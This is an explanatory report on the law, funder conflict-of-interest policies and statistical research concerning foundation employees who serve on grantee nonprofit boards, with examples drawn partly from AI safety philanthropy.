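### The public support test

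Most nonprofits that can qualify as public charities prefer that status because private foundations face stricter rules. Many qualify by getting at least a third of their support over five years from the public, government or other public charities. Gifts from a single private donor count as public support only up to 2 percent of the nonprofit's total support.

Suppose a nonprofit receives $50 million over five years, with $35 million from one private foundation and the rest from donors whose gifts are small enough to count in full as public support. Only $1 million of the foundation's money counts, so public support comes to $16 million, or 32 percent, just under the one-third threshold. Pushing a nonprofit below that threshold with a large gift is usually called "tipping," and it can turn the nonprofit into a private foundation. If the $35 million had come through a public charity, it would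 usually have counted in full, unless the original donor had earmarked it for that nonprofit.

A nonprofit that falls below the one-third threshold can still qualify with as little as 10 percent if other facts show that it has broad support. One of those facts is whether its board represents the public rather than a few donors, so a board full of the main funder's associates could count against it. The rest of the test concerns funding rather than board seats. It affects a funder's influence mainly by giving the nonprofit a reason to find other donors.

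### What Form 990 discloses

Most larger American nonprofits file a public annual return, Form 990, that lists their directors and each director's hours and pay. They also report how many directors are independent and whether any have family or business ties to one another or to senior staff. They state whether they have a written conflict of interest policy, whether directors disclose their conflicts every year, and how they enforce the policy. The tax code doesn't require such a policy, so a nonprofit can lawfully answer that it has none.

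The form is less helpful for finding funder staff. A director generally counts as independent if she and her family receive no significant pay or business from the nonprofit. Even a very large donor can be independent, and a funder's employee in an unpaid seat normally would be too. Public charities also don't have to publish their donors' names. To find the tie, you would need to compare the list of directors with the funder's staff page and its published grants. Private foundations list their grants in their own return, but if the grant officers work for a separate company, the officers' names may not appear there.

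### Trustees in the United Kingdom

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, says in *The essential trustee* that all trustees must act solely in the charity's interests, however they got their seats. The Commission accepts that a seat is one way for a charity to hear from an outside body with an interest in its work, but the trustee isn't there to act for that body.

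The Charity Commission's *Conflicts of interest*, last updated in 2022, defines a conflict of loyalty as a situation in which a trustee's loyalty to someone else could affect her decision, or could appear to. Its examples include loyalty to an employer and loyalty to the body that appointed the trustee, and a funder's employee may have both. A conflict of loyalty can exist even if she gains nothing personally.

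She should declare the conflict early and, in most cases, withdraw from the discussion and the vote. The board should record how it handled the conflict. If the risk is low, the other trustees may let her take part, although a charitable company can do this only if its governing document allows it. For example, the Commission says that a trustee appointed by a religious foundation to one of its schools can usually declare the tie and still take part, because the two organizations have similar purposes.

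A funder might say the same of a grantee that shares its mission. That argument is reasonable when the board is choosing research methods, but weak when it is deciding whether to accept the funder's terms, because the two organizations are then on opposite sides of a negotiation. The Commission's view is that a trustee of two charities bidding for the same contract can't fulfill her duty to either.

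The Commission also wants boards to ask about conflicts before they appoint anyone, and to think carefully about appointing a person whose conflicts would be serious or frequent. If a charity gets most of its income from one funder, almost every budget affects its relationship with that funder, and a trustee who works for the funder might have to leave the room too often to be of much use. If a conflict is especially serious, the trustees may need the Commission's authority to proceed. The Commission can also investigate how trustees handled conflicts, as it did in its inquiry into the charity Effective Ventures. In Scotland, guidance from the charity regulator, OSCR, requires trustees to manage any conflict between a charity and whoever appoints its trustees.

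### Persuasion by a minority director

Suppose one funder employee sits, unpaid, on a five-person American board. She has told the board where she works. She argues for ending a research program that her employer considers unpromising, and she believes her argument. Two colleagues vote with her, one because she convinced him and the other because he worries about next year's grant. The board ends the program, and probably nobody has broken the law.

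Courts are reluctant to second-guess directors who inform themselves and act in good faith. In most states the attorney general is the main outside enforcer, and donors and members of the public usually can't sue. An attorney general would find it hard to prove that a director voted for her employer's sake if the director could give a sensible reason for thinking the nonprofit would benefit.

Section 4958 of the tax code comes closest to recognizing the funder's influence. *Reg. 53.4958-3* defines a public charity's insiders as people in a position to exercise "substantial influence" over it at any time in the previous five years. Voting directors qualify automatically. For others, the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* lists being a substantial contributor as one sign of such influence. But Section 4958 penalizes only excessive benefits, such as an inflated salary or consulting fee, so a funder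 that influences a nonprofit's strategy and takes nothing in return owes no penalty. Any tighter limit has to come from the nonprofit's bylaws or the funder's own policy, such as the Gates Foundation's limits on taking board seats.

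## What funders' own policies allow and forbid

The law lets a funder's employee sit on a grantee's board, so the funder has to decide whether to allow it and on what terms. Large foundations usually set these rules in a conflict of interest policy. Several have published theirs, and the rules differ a good deal.

The Council on Foundations lists benefits of shared board members, such as a better understanding of nonprofits, but it also gives grantmakers reasons to ban the arrangement. A ban gives outsiders less reason to accuse the funder of favoring certain applicants. It also gives staff a clear rule and lets them turn down an invitation to join a board without offending the nonprofit. These reasons all concern the funder's fairness or convenience, and the Council doesn't list the risk that the grantee might lose some independence.

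If a funder allows shared board members, the Council recommends written rules on disclosure and abstention, but warns that such rules reduce the impact of a conflict without resolving it. A program officer may abstain when her foundation considers a grant to a nonprofit she governs, but the colleagues who decide still know about her seat and may not want to disappoint her. Disclosure also lets other members of the foundation's board learn from what their colleague knows about the applicant while allowing for her tie to it, according to an article that the Council on Foundations published in 2003.

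### From near bans to sponsorship

Some foundations nearly ban their staff from serving on grantees' boards. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Code of Conduct* (2024) generally bars staff from governing a current or prospective grantee, and an employee may have to resign from a nonprofit's board if the nonprofit later gets a grant. The exception is for employees who serve at the foundation's request, whom the foundation calls "RF Representatives." A senior vice president has to recommend each appointment, and the general counsel and chief financial officer have to approve it.

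Atlantic Philanthropies, which closed in 2020, had a similar *Conflict of Interest Policy*. An employee who wanted to join a grantee's board or take an advisory role there normally had to persuade the chair of Atlantic's own board, in writing, that the benefits justified the risks. Atlantic made exceptions for associations of grantmakers and for roles that mainly involved passing money on to other groups. It also exempted its outside directors, who were among the people with the most power over its grants, partly because people were less likely to see them as Atlantic's agents.

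Atlantic was unusually frank about the risks. An employee on a grantee's board might feel pressure to "deliver" Atlantic's money, or might draw the foundation into grants outside its main goals. The grantee might become complacent, and other donors might give less. If the nonprofit got into trouble and looked like an arm of Atlantic, the foundation's reputation could suffer. Atlantic thought a seat could still be worthwhile because it gave the nonprofit credibility and expertise, and helped the foundation monitor the nonprofit more closely and understand the field better.

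The concern about other donors could be valid even if, as Fama and Jensen's theory holds, a major donor on the board reassures the rest. A donor might trust the nonprofit more because Atlantic is watching it, and still decide that it needs her money less.

Other foundations allow staff to serve on a grantee's board if they get permission. The Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* (2023) requires program officers and senior staff to get approval from the chief legal officer and the president before they join. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires permission from the president, who may give it only if the service doesn't compromise Hewlett's interests. The policy has no equivalent condition for the grantee's interests.

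The MacArthur Foundation is more permissive about unpaid seats. Its *Volunteer Activities* encourages staff to volunteer, including on boards, as long as they disclose it. Its *Conflicts of Interest* counts a board seat as a "material affiliation," so the employee normally can't work on a grant to that nonprofit. Staff ordinarily can't take paid seats at current, past or likely grantees unless the president makes an exception. The Open Society Foundations' *Conflict of Interest, Gift, and Hospitality Policy* (2021) refers staff to a separate policy on grantee boards, which applies whether they serve as representatives or in a personal capacity.

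The Gates Foundation's *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* describes when the foundation will sponsor an employee's board seat, but Coefficient Giving generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards.

| Funder and date | Staff on grantees' boards | Who approves | Recusal | Observers and other alternatives | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation, November 2024 | Generally forbidden, except at the foundation's request | General counsel and chief financial officer | Representative may oversee a grant but not approve it | Advisory roles possible with approval | Annual list of representatives to the audit committee |
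| Atlantic, undated | Forbidden, with exceptions | Chair of Atlantic's board | From all consideration of the grant | None listed; same rule for advisers | On Atlantic's website, for approved grants |
| Coefficient Giving, copy of June 2026 | Generally discouraged, allowed under certain conditions | Not specified | Legal team decides case by case | Observing, or giving detailed feedback | Internal |
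| Mellon Foundation, August 2023 | Allowed with permission | Chief legal officer and president | From the board's deliberation and vote, if Mellon finds a conflict | None listed | Annual statement to the chief legal officer |
| Hewlett Foundation, March 2020 | Allowed with permission | President | From the grant decision, with looser rules for approved seats | None listed | Annual statement, and to Hewlett's board before a grant |
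| Open Society Foundations, June 2021 | Separate policy | Separate policy | From the grant decision, unless the separate policy allows otherwise | None listed | To a conflict of interest committee |
| MacArthur Foundation, undated | Unpaid seats allowed | None for unpaid seats; president for paid seats at grantees | From the grant process, unless serving at the foundation's written request | None listed | Annual internal form |
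| Gates Foundation, May 2010 | Sponsored in listed cases | Senior manager; chief executive for exceptions | From the grantee's discussions of Gates grants, and from final approval at Gates | Observers, advisers, outside experts, closer reporting | To the grantee and in the foundation's grant records |

### Looser rules for the seats a funder wants

Four of these foundations relax their usual rules for seats they have approved or requested. Once the Rockefeller Foundation has approved a representative at a nonprofit, it no longer treats grants to that nonprofit as a conflict, provided she follows the recusal process. She may help oversee the grant, but someone else has to approve the grant, the grantee's reports and any extension. MacArthur lets an employee take part in the grant process if she is affiliated with the grantee at MacArthur's written request.

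Hewlett normally forbids staff to use their personal influence to help an organization they are affiliated with, and tells them to leave discussions of that organization's grants. It exempts staff whose seats it has approved under its separate guidelines on grantee boards. Open Society makes a similar exception to its recusal rule.

Relaxing the rules for employees who serve at a grantee at the funder's request makes sense if the aim is to prevent favoritism at the funder. Those employees are doing their job, whereas someone who joined a friend's nonprofit in her spare time has a private reason to want it to get money. But the grantee should worry more about an employee the funder asked to serve, because she is there on the funder's behalf. A funder that relaxes its rules for her has dealt with the grantmaking conflict but may have left a bigger governance conflict. The separate guidelines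 at Hewlett and Open Society could contain other limits that make up for this.

### When the Gates Foundation sponsors a seat

The Gates Foundation's rules are the most detailed of the eight, but they date from May 2010, so its current practice may differ. When the foundation sponsors an employee's seat on a board, it treats the service as part of her job. It pays her expenses, gives her time for meetings and insures her against claims over her work as a director. She has to get written approval, look into the nonprofit's finances and governance, and take training in a director's duties.

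The foundation will sponsor a seat in five situations:

- It is creating a new organization and providing significant funding.
- It is already a significant source of an organization's funding.
- The grantee will hold or invest significant grant money for a long time.
- It has made a charitable investment in a nonprofit, such as a loan.
- The organization is a major membership body for the nonprofit sector, such as an association of foundations.

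A grant is "significant" if it is more than $20 million or more than 50 percent of the organization's funding in any one year. A $25 million grant to an organization with a $1 billion budget qualifies, and so does a $300,000 grant to a group that spends $500,000. The foundation applies the same rules to both, though its employee would probably have much more influence in the small group, which might have to close if the grant ended.

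Sponsorship can last as long as the Gates Foundation thinks it necessary, but managers are supposed to review it every year. They are supposed to ask whether the nonprofit has found other funders and independent directors, and whether the foundation could get what it wants with less risk. The foundation therefore has a reason to withdraw its employee if the nonprofit becomes less dependent on it.

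A program officer who manages a grant can't also sit on the grantee's board unless the foundation's chief executive approves. The foundation generally limits these approvals to organizations it is forming, where the program officer can serve on the first board while it recruits more directors. The exception matters because the first directors usually choose the chief executive, agree on the initial strategy and select the directors who follow. A program officer could take part in all of these decisions while managing the grant that funds the organization.

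The Gates Foundation also bars its representatives from holding a majority of a grantee's board seats, a veto over the grantee's actions, or supermajority voting rights. It gives mostly tax and legal reasons, including the payout rule discussed in the previous section. The limit is stricter than the law in one respect, because it counts ordinary employees, who usually aren't insiders for tax purposes. It would still allow two representatives on a board of five, where they would need only one more vote for a majority.

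A sponsored director has to stay out of the grantee board's discussions about grants or contracts from the foundation, and she can't give final approval to such a grant at the foundation. She can't accept fees for serving, and the foundation won't sponsor anyone who worked for the grantee in the previous 12 months.

The recusal rule can conflict with one of the reasons for sponsoring a seat. Where Gates is a significant funder, the director is supposed to oversee how the grantee spends the foundation's money and how its projects are going, but she has to leave when the board discusses the foundation's grants. She can still do that job if the rule covers only new requests and the terms of the grant, but she can't do much of it if the rule covers any discussion of how the grantee spends the money.

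The Gates Foundation warns that a director's legal duties can be "at direct odds with the underlying reasons" the foundation might have for wanting a seat on a grantee's board. When a foundation employee acts as a director, her duty of loyalty to the grantee outweighs her duty to the foundation, even though the foundation proposed her and pays her expenses. The foundation gives the example of a board deciding on the grantee's annual strategy, where one option may be better for the grantee's long-term health and another may fit the foundation's strategy much more closely. The director has a conflict even if she gains nothing personally.

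The foundation also warns about the confidentiality problem described earlier, in which a director generally can't pass on bad news about the grantee without the grantee's consent. This is a serious drawback for a funder that wanted the seat to monitor its money, because it could learn less from a director who respects her duty of confidentiality than from a grant officer who asks for the accounts.

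These rules apply to seats that the foundation sponsors. Employees may also join boards for professional development or as community service, and they don't need a manager's approval for community service. The Gates Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2010) still requires them to disclose the tie and give up decision-making authority over any foundation matter where they have a conflict. It doesn't require them to leave any discussion at the grantee.

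### Observers as a safeguard

The Gates Foundation expects staff to consider alternatives before it sponsors a board seat. An outside expert could represent the foundation on the board. An employee could observe board meetings, or join an advisory board or investment committee. The grantee could set up a separate advisory board for funders. The foundation could also ask for the board's papers and minutes and require more reports. All of these keep the foundation's own staff off the governing board, although the outside expert would still vote there.

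Gates and Coefficient both suggest using board observers. This helps the funder because an observer has fewer legal duties than a director and is less exposed to lawsuits. She also has less trouble serving two organizations, because she normally owes loyalty to only one of them. The grantee doesn't have to worry about how she might vote, since observers have no vote.

But a grantee that has a funder's employee as an observer instead of a director also gives up the protection of a director's legal duties, including confidentiality. If the board is discussing what it would do without the funder's money, it may prefer a director who has to act in the grantee's interest to an observer who doesn't.

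Serving as an observer instead of a director also doesn't keep an employee away from the grant. The Gates Foundation lets an employee manage a grant while serving on the grantee's advisory board or steering committee, if she has no legal duty to govern and her manager approves. She has no vote, but the grantee's staff know she manages their grant and may take her advice more seriously than a director's. Coefficient Giving doesn't specify whether an observer may also investigate the grantee's next grant.

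An observer is a better safeguard if the grantee sets the terms in writing. The grantee could have her sign a confidentiality agreement that lists what she may tell the funder. It could also ask her to leave while the board discusses the funder's grant, reviews the chief executive or considers how to replace the funder's money.

### How Coefficient Giving's position changed

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used to disclose its staff's ties to grantees in its public descriptions of grants. It generally stopped in August 2017, and it removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand the case for a grant.

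Open Philanthropy gave two reasons. Its views on which information was important to share had changed, and it thought that some disclosures intruded unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Grant investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. Open Philanthropy said it didn't avoid all grants where such ties existed because its investigators often had deep experience and strong connections in their fields, and ruling out everyone they knew would mean passing up some of its best opportunities.

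Privacy is a strong argument against disclosing friendships and romances but a weak one against disclosing board seats, because directors' names are usually public anyway and a funder reveals little by saying that one of them is its employee. After the 2017 decision, readers could no longer count on finding board seats on a grant page, though the decision didn't hide them completely. Atlantic, by contrast, promised to publish conflicts on its website for the grants it approved.

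Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, as it stood in August 2025, had no section on nonprofit boards. Its examples of conflicts included an employee married to an executive at a grantee and an employee on the board of a company that sold services to Open Philanthropy, but not an employee on a grantee's board. Grant investigators did have to disclose any interest that might conflict with their work, which would cover a seat on a grantee's board.

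By June 2026, Coefficient Giving had added a section on boards to its public summary. It now "generally" discourages board service, especially at current or potential grantees. It allows such service under conditions it doesn't list, and encourages employees to consider observing board meetings or just giving the nonprofit detailed feedback.

The public text therefore changed between August 2025 and June 2026, a period that includes the November 2025 name change. It's harder to tell when the practice changed. Both versions summarize a longer internal policy, so Coefficient may have discouraged board seats internally for years before saying so publicly. But in both versions it also promises to update the page to reflect material changes to the policy, so a new rule is a plausible explanation.

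Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase "generally discourage" how many seats to expect. It could describe a funder that approves one exception every few years or one that approves most requests after a conversation. Coefficient Giving could clarify this by publishing the conditions for an exception and a list of employees who serve on grantees' boards. The Rockefeller Foundation already compiles such a list every year for its audit committee.

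Coefficient's rules bind only its own staff, so employees of other AI safety funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the OpenAI Foundation, would follow their own employer's rules. Much of AI safety's early funding and staff came from the effective altruism movement. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jeff Kaufman checked which of the movement's organizations had published conflict-of-interest policies. Many hadn't, including some that made grants. An organization can have a policy without publishing it, though. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, replied that it had one in its staff handbook and later shared it publicly.

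### One board, three decisions

An example helps show how these rules differ. Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year on AI safety research, and $7 million of it comes from one funder. One of the nonprofit's five directors is a program officer at that funder. This year the board has to decide whether to ask the funder to renew its grant, whether to switch to a research agenda the funder prefers, and whether to dismiss the executive director.

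At Gates, the seat would qualify for sponsorship because the funder supplies more than half the budget. At Coefficient, the program officer would first have been advised not to take it. Suppose she got approval in both cases.

| Decision | Under the Gates Foundation's rules | Under Coefficient Giving's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's request for renewal | She stays out of the board's discussion | No rule for the nonprofit's board |
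| The funder's decision on that request | She can't give final approval, and can't manage the grant unless the chief executive agrees | If she works on the grant, she discloses the seat, and the legal team decides whether she must step aside |
| The new research agenda | She should disclose her conflict, but may normally take part and vote | No rule for the nonprofit's board |
| Dismissal of the executive director | No specific rule, so she may normally take part and vote | No rule for the nonprofit's board |

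The renewal request is the easiest decision, because the nonprofit and the funder are on opposite sides. Gates would keep its employee out of the nonprofit's discussion and wouldn't let her make the final decision at the foundation. Coefficient focuses on its own handling of the grant. Its legal team could tell the people approving the grant about her seat, ask an independent reviewer to assess the grant, or have her step aside completely, depending on how serious the conflict is and whether anyone else can do the review.

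The research agenda is much harder. Suppose the other four directors split evenly, so the program officer's vote decides. This is close to the Gates Foundation's example of a conflict, in which a grantee must choose between its long-term health and the foundation's strategy. But the foundation lists only three steps for dealing with conflicts: identifying them, staying out of the grantee's discussions of Gates money, and leaving final approval of the grant to someone else. If the program officer has identified the conflict and believes the new agenda is best for the nonprofit, she can vote for it.

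The nonprofit's chair might argue that she should leave the discussion anyway. If the grant agreement names the old research agenda, the board can't switch without asking the funder to amend the agreement, so the discussion is partly about the grant. That is reasonable, but when a funder supplies 70 percent of the budget, the same argument applies to hiring plans, salaries and almost everything else that costs money. On a strict reading she would miss most of the important discussions, rather than only the request for money, as she would on a narrow one.

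Neither funder has a specific rule for votes on dismissing the executive director, though this may be the most important decision the board ever makes. The program officer may know something relevant that she can't share. Suppose a colleague has told her privately that the funder won't renew the grant while the current executive director stays. The other directors would want to know that before they voted, but funders often require their staff to keep such plans secret. The Mellon Foundation, for example, forbids program officers to reveal confidential information about its plans and grants, even after they leave the foundation. If she votes for dismissal without telling the other directors, they may think she is judging only the executive director's work.

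In this case, the safeguards mostly address the grantmaking conflict, as do those of the other six funders. Of the eight, only Gates tells employees to leave any discussions at the grantee, and only those about Gates's own grants. None of the eight has a published rule requiring employees to abstain on the grantee's strategy or the choice of its chief executive.

Some of the funders' other rules reduce their influence over a grantee's strategy. A ban on board seats removes the funder's vote, and discouraging seats or requiring permission for them probably makes them less common. The Gates Foundation's limit on the number of votes keeps its representatives from passing a strategy by themselves. Training may also help if it convinces an employee that she must vote against her employer when the grantee's interests require it. But once she is on the board, her votes on strategy depend mainly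 on her own judgment and on the legal duty of loyalty, which outsiders can rarely enforce.

It isn't obvious that funders should fill this gap. The nonprofit may have invited the program officer because she understands the research, and a rule against voting on strategy would leave her little to do as a director. A funder that wrote detailed rules for how its employee acts on another organization's board would also be interfering in that organization's affairs, even if it meant well.

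The grantee can write the rules itself. For instance, it could let the board change the research agenda or dismiss the executive director only if a majority of the directors unconnected to the funder approves. In the example, three of the other four would have to agree. The program officer could still argue for either decision, but she couldn't break a tie. However, two directors loyal to a bad executive director could then protect him, even if the program officer and the other two wanted him gone. A board that doubts it would be willing to dismiss people might reasonably prefer to let the funder's employee vote.

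## Statistical studies of shared board members and grants

Funders' conflict-of-interest policies are based on the assumption that a shared board member can change an organization's decisions. Most statistical studies address the narrower question of whether nonprofits with well-connected boards get more grant money, and they generally do. Few studies look at links between a nonprofit and the foundation that funds it, and it is hard to find one that measures whether a funder's employee changed a nonprofit's strategy.

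### Well-connected nonprofits and grants

In *Network Connections and Competitively Awarded Funding*, Faulk, Willems and colleagues (2016) studied 402 nonprofits and 68 foundations in one metropolitan area. They found that nonprofits whose boards were better connected to foundations and other nonprofits were more successful at winning foundation grants. Part of this association was indirect, through the number of grants a nonprofit had already received, its size, its financial health and its fundraising spending. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a large nonprofit with a good fundraising team can attract well-connected directors, who may then help it grow further.

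*Interlocking Boards of Trustees and Grant Acquisition Among Homeless Service Organizations*, a 2013 article, used data on shared trustees in 1999 and 2003 to predict which of 523 nonprofits would get a grant for the first time in 2006. Nonprofits with shared trustees were more likely to get one. Because these were first grants, earlier grants can't have led to the connections. But a capable chief executive might recruit well-connected trustees in 2003 and write a winning application in 2006 without their help. Organizations that serve homeless people also rely heavily on government and community funding, so the result may not apply to private foundations.

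*Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards* (Wang and Elfenbein, 2026) cites a study by Bloch and colleagues (2020) of more than 3,000 nonprofits around Washington, DC. Nonprofits with interlocked boards, meaning boards that share directors, were better governed, ran more efficiently and received more donations. One explanation is that directors carry good practices from one nonprofit to another, which doesn't require a funder to be involved.

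Foundations may also prefer to fund people they know. *Allocative Failures* (Kallman 2017) uses case studies to examine how foundations award grants for international development, and finds that they do so through personal networks. Kallman considers this a failure of the system because it can shut out organizations that lack the right contacts.

### What one result means in dollars

Few of these studies report results that are easy to convert into sums of money. *The Differential Effect of Location on Interlocking Boards and Rewards*, a working paper by Paarlberg, Hannibal and McGinnis (2017), is an exception. It covers 650 nonprofits in two American metropolitan areas that received grants in 2012 from local funders such as United Ways, community foundations and Jewish charitable funds. The researchers used tax returns to list 20,601 board members, mostly as of 2010, and counted how many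 each nonprofit shared with other organizations in the sample.

In their main result, a one-unit increase in the size of a nonprofit's network goes with grants about 44 percent larger, if the other measured factors stay the same. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 67 percent. The 44 percent is converted from a coefficient of 0.365, because the analysis used the natural logarithm of the grants that the funders allocated.

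The network measure also seems to be a logarithm, since its highest value is 5.118 and a plain count would be a whole number. If so, one unit is roughly the difference between two shared directors and seven. Nonprofits in the sample received an average of about $183,000 in allocated grants, but a few very large grants raise that average, and a more typical amount was about $49,000. For a nonprofit receiving that typical amount, having seven shared directors instead of two would be associated with about $21,000 more in grants.

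This calculation accounts for each nonprofit's assets, age, city and field, but all the factors together explain only about 15 percent of the variation in the size of grants. The study's main question was whether location matters. Nonprofits in mostly nonwhite neighborhoods shared fewer directors with other organizations, and this difference was associated with grants about 8 percent smaller.

The prestige of a nonprofit's connections, as distinct from their number, made no measurable difference to the grants that funders allocated. It did matter when individual donors chose the recipients, perhaps because donors know less about nonprofits than professional grantmakers do and rely more on reputation. *How you do or whom you know?* (Paarlberg, McGinnis and Hannibal, 2017), a related conference paper on nine local funders, reported preliminary evidence that large nonprofits gain more from high-status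 boards than small nonprofits do.

Paarlberg and colleagues planned to account separately for directors whom a nonprofit shared with a grantmaker, but their reported results count a director shared with a local museum the same as one shared with the United Way. The 44 percent therefore doesn't measure the value of having a funder on the board. Every nonprofit in the sample also received a grant, so the study can't show whether connections help a nonprofit get one at all.

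### Links between foundations and their grantees

Tremblay-Boire (2015) studied direct links between foundations and nonprofits in a chapter of her doctoral dissertation, *International Grantmaking by American Foundations*. Her sample included 112 foundations in Washington State that made grants for international work in 2011, and 100 nonprofits in the western United States that received them. She compared these nonprofits with 96 others from the same counties and fields that had received nothing from these foundations. She counted a link if one person sat on both boards, or sat on one board and was a senior employee of the other organization.

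She found 17 links, which involved 15 of the grantees and none of the comparison nonprofits. If links were unrelated to grants, the chance of all 15 linked nonprofits being grantees would be about one in 40,000.

That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but size is a good one. The grantees had an average revenue of $34 million and about twelve board members. The dissertation's averages imply that the comparison nonprofits had about $600,000 and seven board members. A big international charity has more directors who could also sit on a foundation's board, and it is more attractive to a foundation trustee looking for a board to join. Tremblay-Boire deliberately didn't match nonprofits by size, because grants make a nonprofit bigger. She tried to adjust for revenue afterwards, but her method couldn't give a finite estimate of how much a link helps, because every linked nonprofit had a grant.

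She could estimate the effect for grants from community foundations, which raise their money from the public. Each link to any foundation in the sample multiplied a nonprofit's odds of getting such a grant by about 4.4, so one link would raise a 10 percent chance to about 33 percent. But only about 25 nonprofits received these grants, and the plausible range for the multiplier runs from 1.1 to 18. The result also contradicted her prediction that links would matter least at community foundations because they are more exposed to public criticism than family foundations.

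Links seemed to matter less for grant size. Among all 100 grantees, each link was associated with about 54 percent more money, but the data are consistent with anything from 24 percent less to three times as much.

Tremblay-Boire then looked at five of the linked nonprofits to see whether the link or the grant came first. The link probably came first in three cases. For example, a trustee of one family foundation joined the board of Direct Relief International, a medical aid charity, in fiscal year 2004. The foundation had given the charity nothing in the previous two years, but gave $1,000 in 2004 and $20,000 in each of several later years. At another charity, Agros International, the grants came first. The foundation had supported Agros since at least 2002, and the charity's founder joined the foundation's board in 2010. In the fifth case, the link appeared irrelevant.

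Her interviews at seven foundations were also mixed. One family foundation said it tries to give significant support to any nonprofit where a family member is heavily involved. A corporate foundation said it tries to ignore such ties. A trustee of the largest family foundation in the group said her seat wasn't the reason a nonprofit got a grant, because she and her colleagues join boards of organizations they already trust. If that is common, existing trust leads to both the seat and the grant, and removing the seat wouldn't change the grant.

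Almost none of this evidence concerns program officers. The 112 foundations listed about nine senior employees in total and more than 500 board members, so most of the links probably ran through trustees. A program officer who wants to give more has to persuade her colleagues, unlike a trustee who is also the donor.

### Donors and business executives as directors

Other studies examine what directors do for a nonprofit once they join its board. Jeffrey Callen, April Klein and Daniel Tinkelman (2003) studied nonprofits in New York State and found that those with major donors on their boards tended to be more efficient. This fits Fama and Jensen's theory that donors make good monitors, though efficient nonprofits may also attract major donors. Charter schools with donors on their boards similarly have stronger finances and higher student achievement.

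A nonprofit's efficiency is a poor guide to a donor's influence over its strategy. A donor might persuade a nonprofit to spend less on administration without changing its research agenda, or change the agenda completely without affecting administrative costs.

The before-and-after study by Wang and Elfenbein comes closer to measuring strategy. It followed 5,442 American nonprofits that appointed a business executive to the board after at least two years without one, and compared each with similar nonprofits that appointed other kinds of directors in the same year. Contributions other than government grants then rose about 12 percent relative to the comparison group. For example, a nonprofit's contributions might grow from $1 million to $1.2 million while those of similar nonprofits grew from $1 million to $1.07 million.

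Comparing changes rather than levels removes the effect of anything permanent about a nonprofit, such as its location or the appeal of its cause, but not the effect of things that change at about the time of the appointment. For example, a nonprofit might recruit a business executive because it is planning a large expansion, and its contributions would then have grown even without the appointment.

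Wang and Elfenbein also compared the nonprofits' mission statements before and after the appointment. They excluded organizations that had recently changed theirs, to avoid mistaking an existing trend for the new director's influence. They found modest changes in wording and a small increase in new programs, which is evidence that a nonprofit's purpose can shift a little when its board changes. But most business executives don't work for a foundation that funds the nonprofit, and a mission statement is a crude measure of strategy, since an AI safety laboratory could abandon half of its research and still describe its mission in the same words.

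### How common funder staff are on grantees' boards

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how often foundation employees sit on the boards of nonprofits their foundations fund. In the closest survey, Buteau and Glickman (2015) of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which researches foundations, asked the chief executives of 64 American foundations, each giving at least $10 million a year, about their own boards. According to The NonProfit Times, the original donor sat on 22 percent of these boards and a relative of the donor on 50 percent. These figures show how much say donors keep over their foundations, but not how many foundation employees sit on grantees' boards.

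As a rough guide for one region, about 15 percent of the grantees Tremblay-Boire studied had a link to at least one of the foundations, but not always to one that funded them. Her count would also miss junior staff, because tax returns list only the most senior or best-paid employees. A program officer on a grantee's board would be listed as a director in the grantee's return but often would not appear in the foundation's.

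Without a proper count of how often funders' employees sit on their grantees' boards, we can't tell whether AI safety is unusual. If a funder had an employee on the board of one in seven of its AI safety grantees, that might be ordinary for a foundation of its size or several times the normal rate.

### Why the existing studies can't settle the question

A funder can steer a nonprofit without the nonprofit's grants growing. If a funder's employee persuaded a nonprofit to replace its main research program with another of the same cost, its income, number of grants and administrative spending could all stay the same, and most of these studies would show no effect.

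Foundations also rarely publish the applications they reject, so researchers can't easily compare connected and unconnected nonprofits that applied for the same grant. They have to compare grantees with nonprofits that received nothing, many of which may never have applied. They then can't tell from the data whether a director told a nonprofit that a grant was available or got a weak application approved.

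These studies make it plausible that connections help nonprofits raise money. They give much less reason to think that a funder's employee brings in more than any other well-connected director would, and they barely test the employee's influence on strategy.

### A study that could test influence on strategy

A better study would track what grantees work on before and after a funder's employee joins or leaves the board. Researchers could sort each grantee's spending, publications and job advertisements by topic, starting three years before the change. The sorters shouldn't know which grantees had a funder's employee on the board. For each year, the researchers would calculate what share of each grantee's work was on topics the funder had publicly said it preferred.

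The controls would be grantees that appointed a different kind of director that year but were in the same field, of similar size and equally dependent on the same funder.

Suppose the funder's preferred topics rise from 40 to 60 percent of the work at grantees that gain one of its employees as a director, and from 40 to 52 percent at the control grantees. The 12-point rise in the control group could reflect the funder's money or new ideas in the field. The extra 8 points in the first group would be the estimated effect of having the employee on the board.

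However, funders don't assign board seats at random. A funder might send an employee to a grantee's board because the grantee has decided to change direction. Departures could be more informative, provided that they have nothing to do with the grantee. If an employee leaves the board because she has taken a job elsewhere, or because the funder has banned board service for everyone, the timing has little to do with the nonprofit's plans. Coefficient Giving's published guidance discouraging board service could produce such departures if it led several employees to resign from boards at about the same time.

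A change in the funder's own priorities would be an even better test of whether board seats influence grantees. Suppose a foundation that has favored technical research starts to favor policy work, and its employees already sit on the boards of some grantees. It couldn't have chosen those grantees for agreeing with a view it didn't yet hold. If they turn to policy work sooner than grantees that depend equally on its money but have none of its employees on their boards, the board seats probably contributed to the change.

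The main practical difficulty is finding enough cases. The share of a grantee's work on the funder's topics can change for unrelated reasons. If those changes had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 63 grantees with a funder's employee on the board and 63 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points. With ten of each, they could reliably detect only an effect of about 25 points, which would be a dramatic change in a grantee's work.

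AI safety alone may not provide enough seats, so the study would probably have to combine data from several funders and fields. It would need records like the Rockefeller Foundation's annual list of representatives. Grantees would also have to share budgets broken down by project, since tax returns usually group spending into a few large programs.

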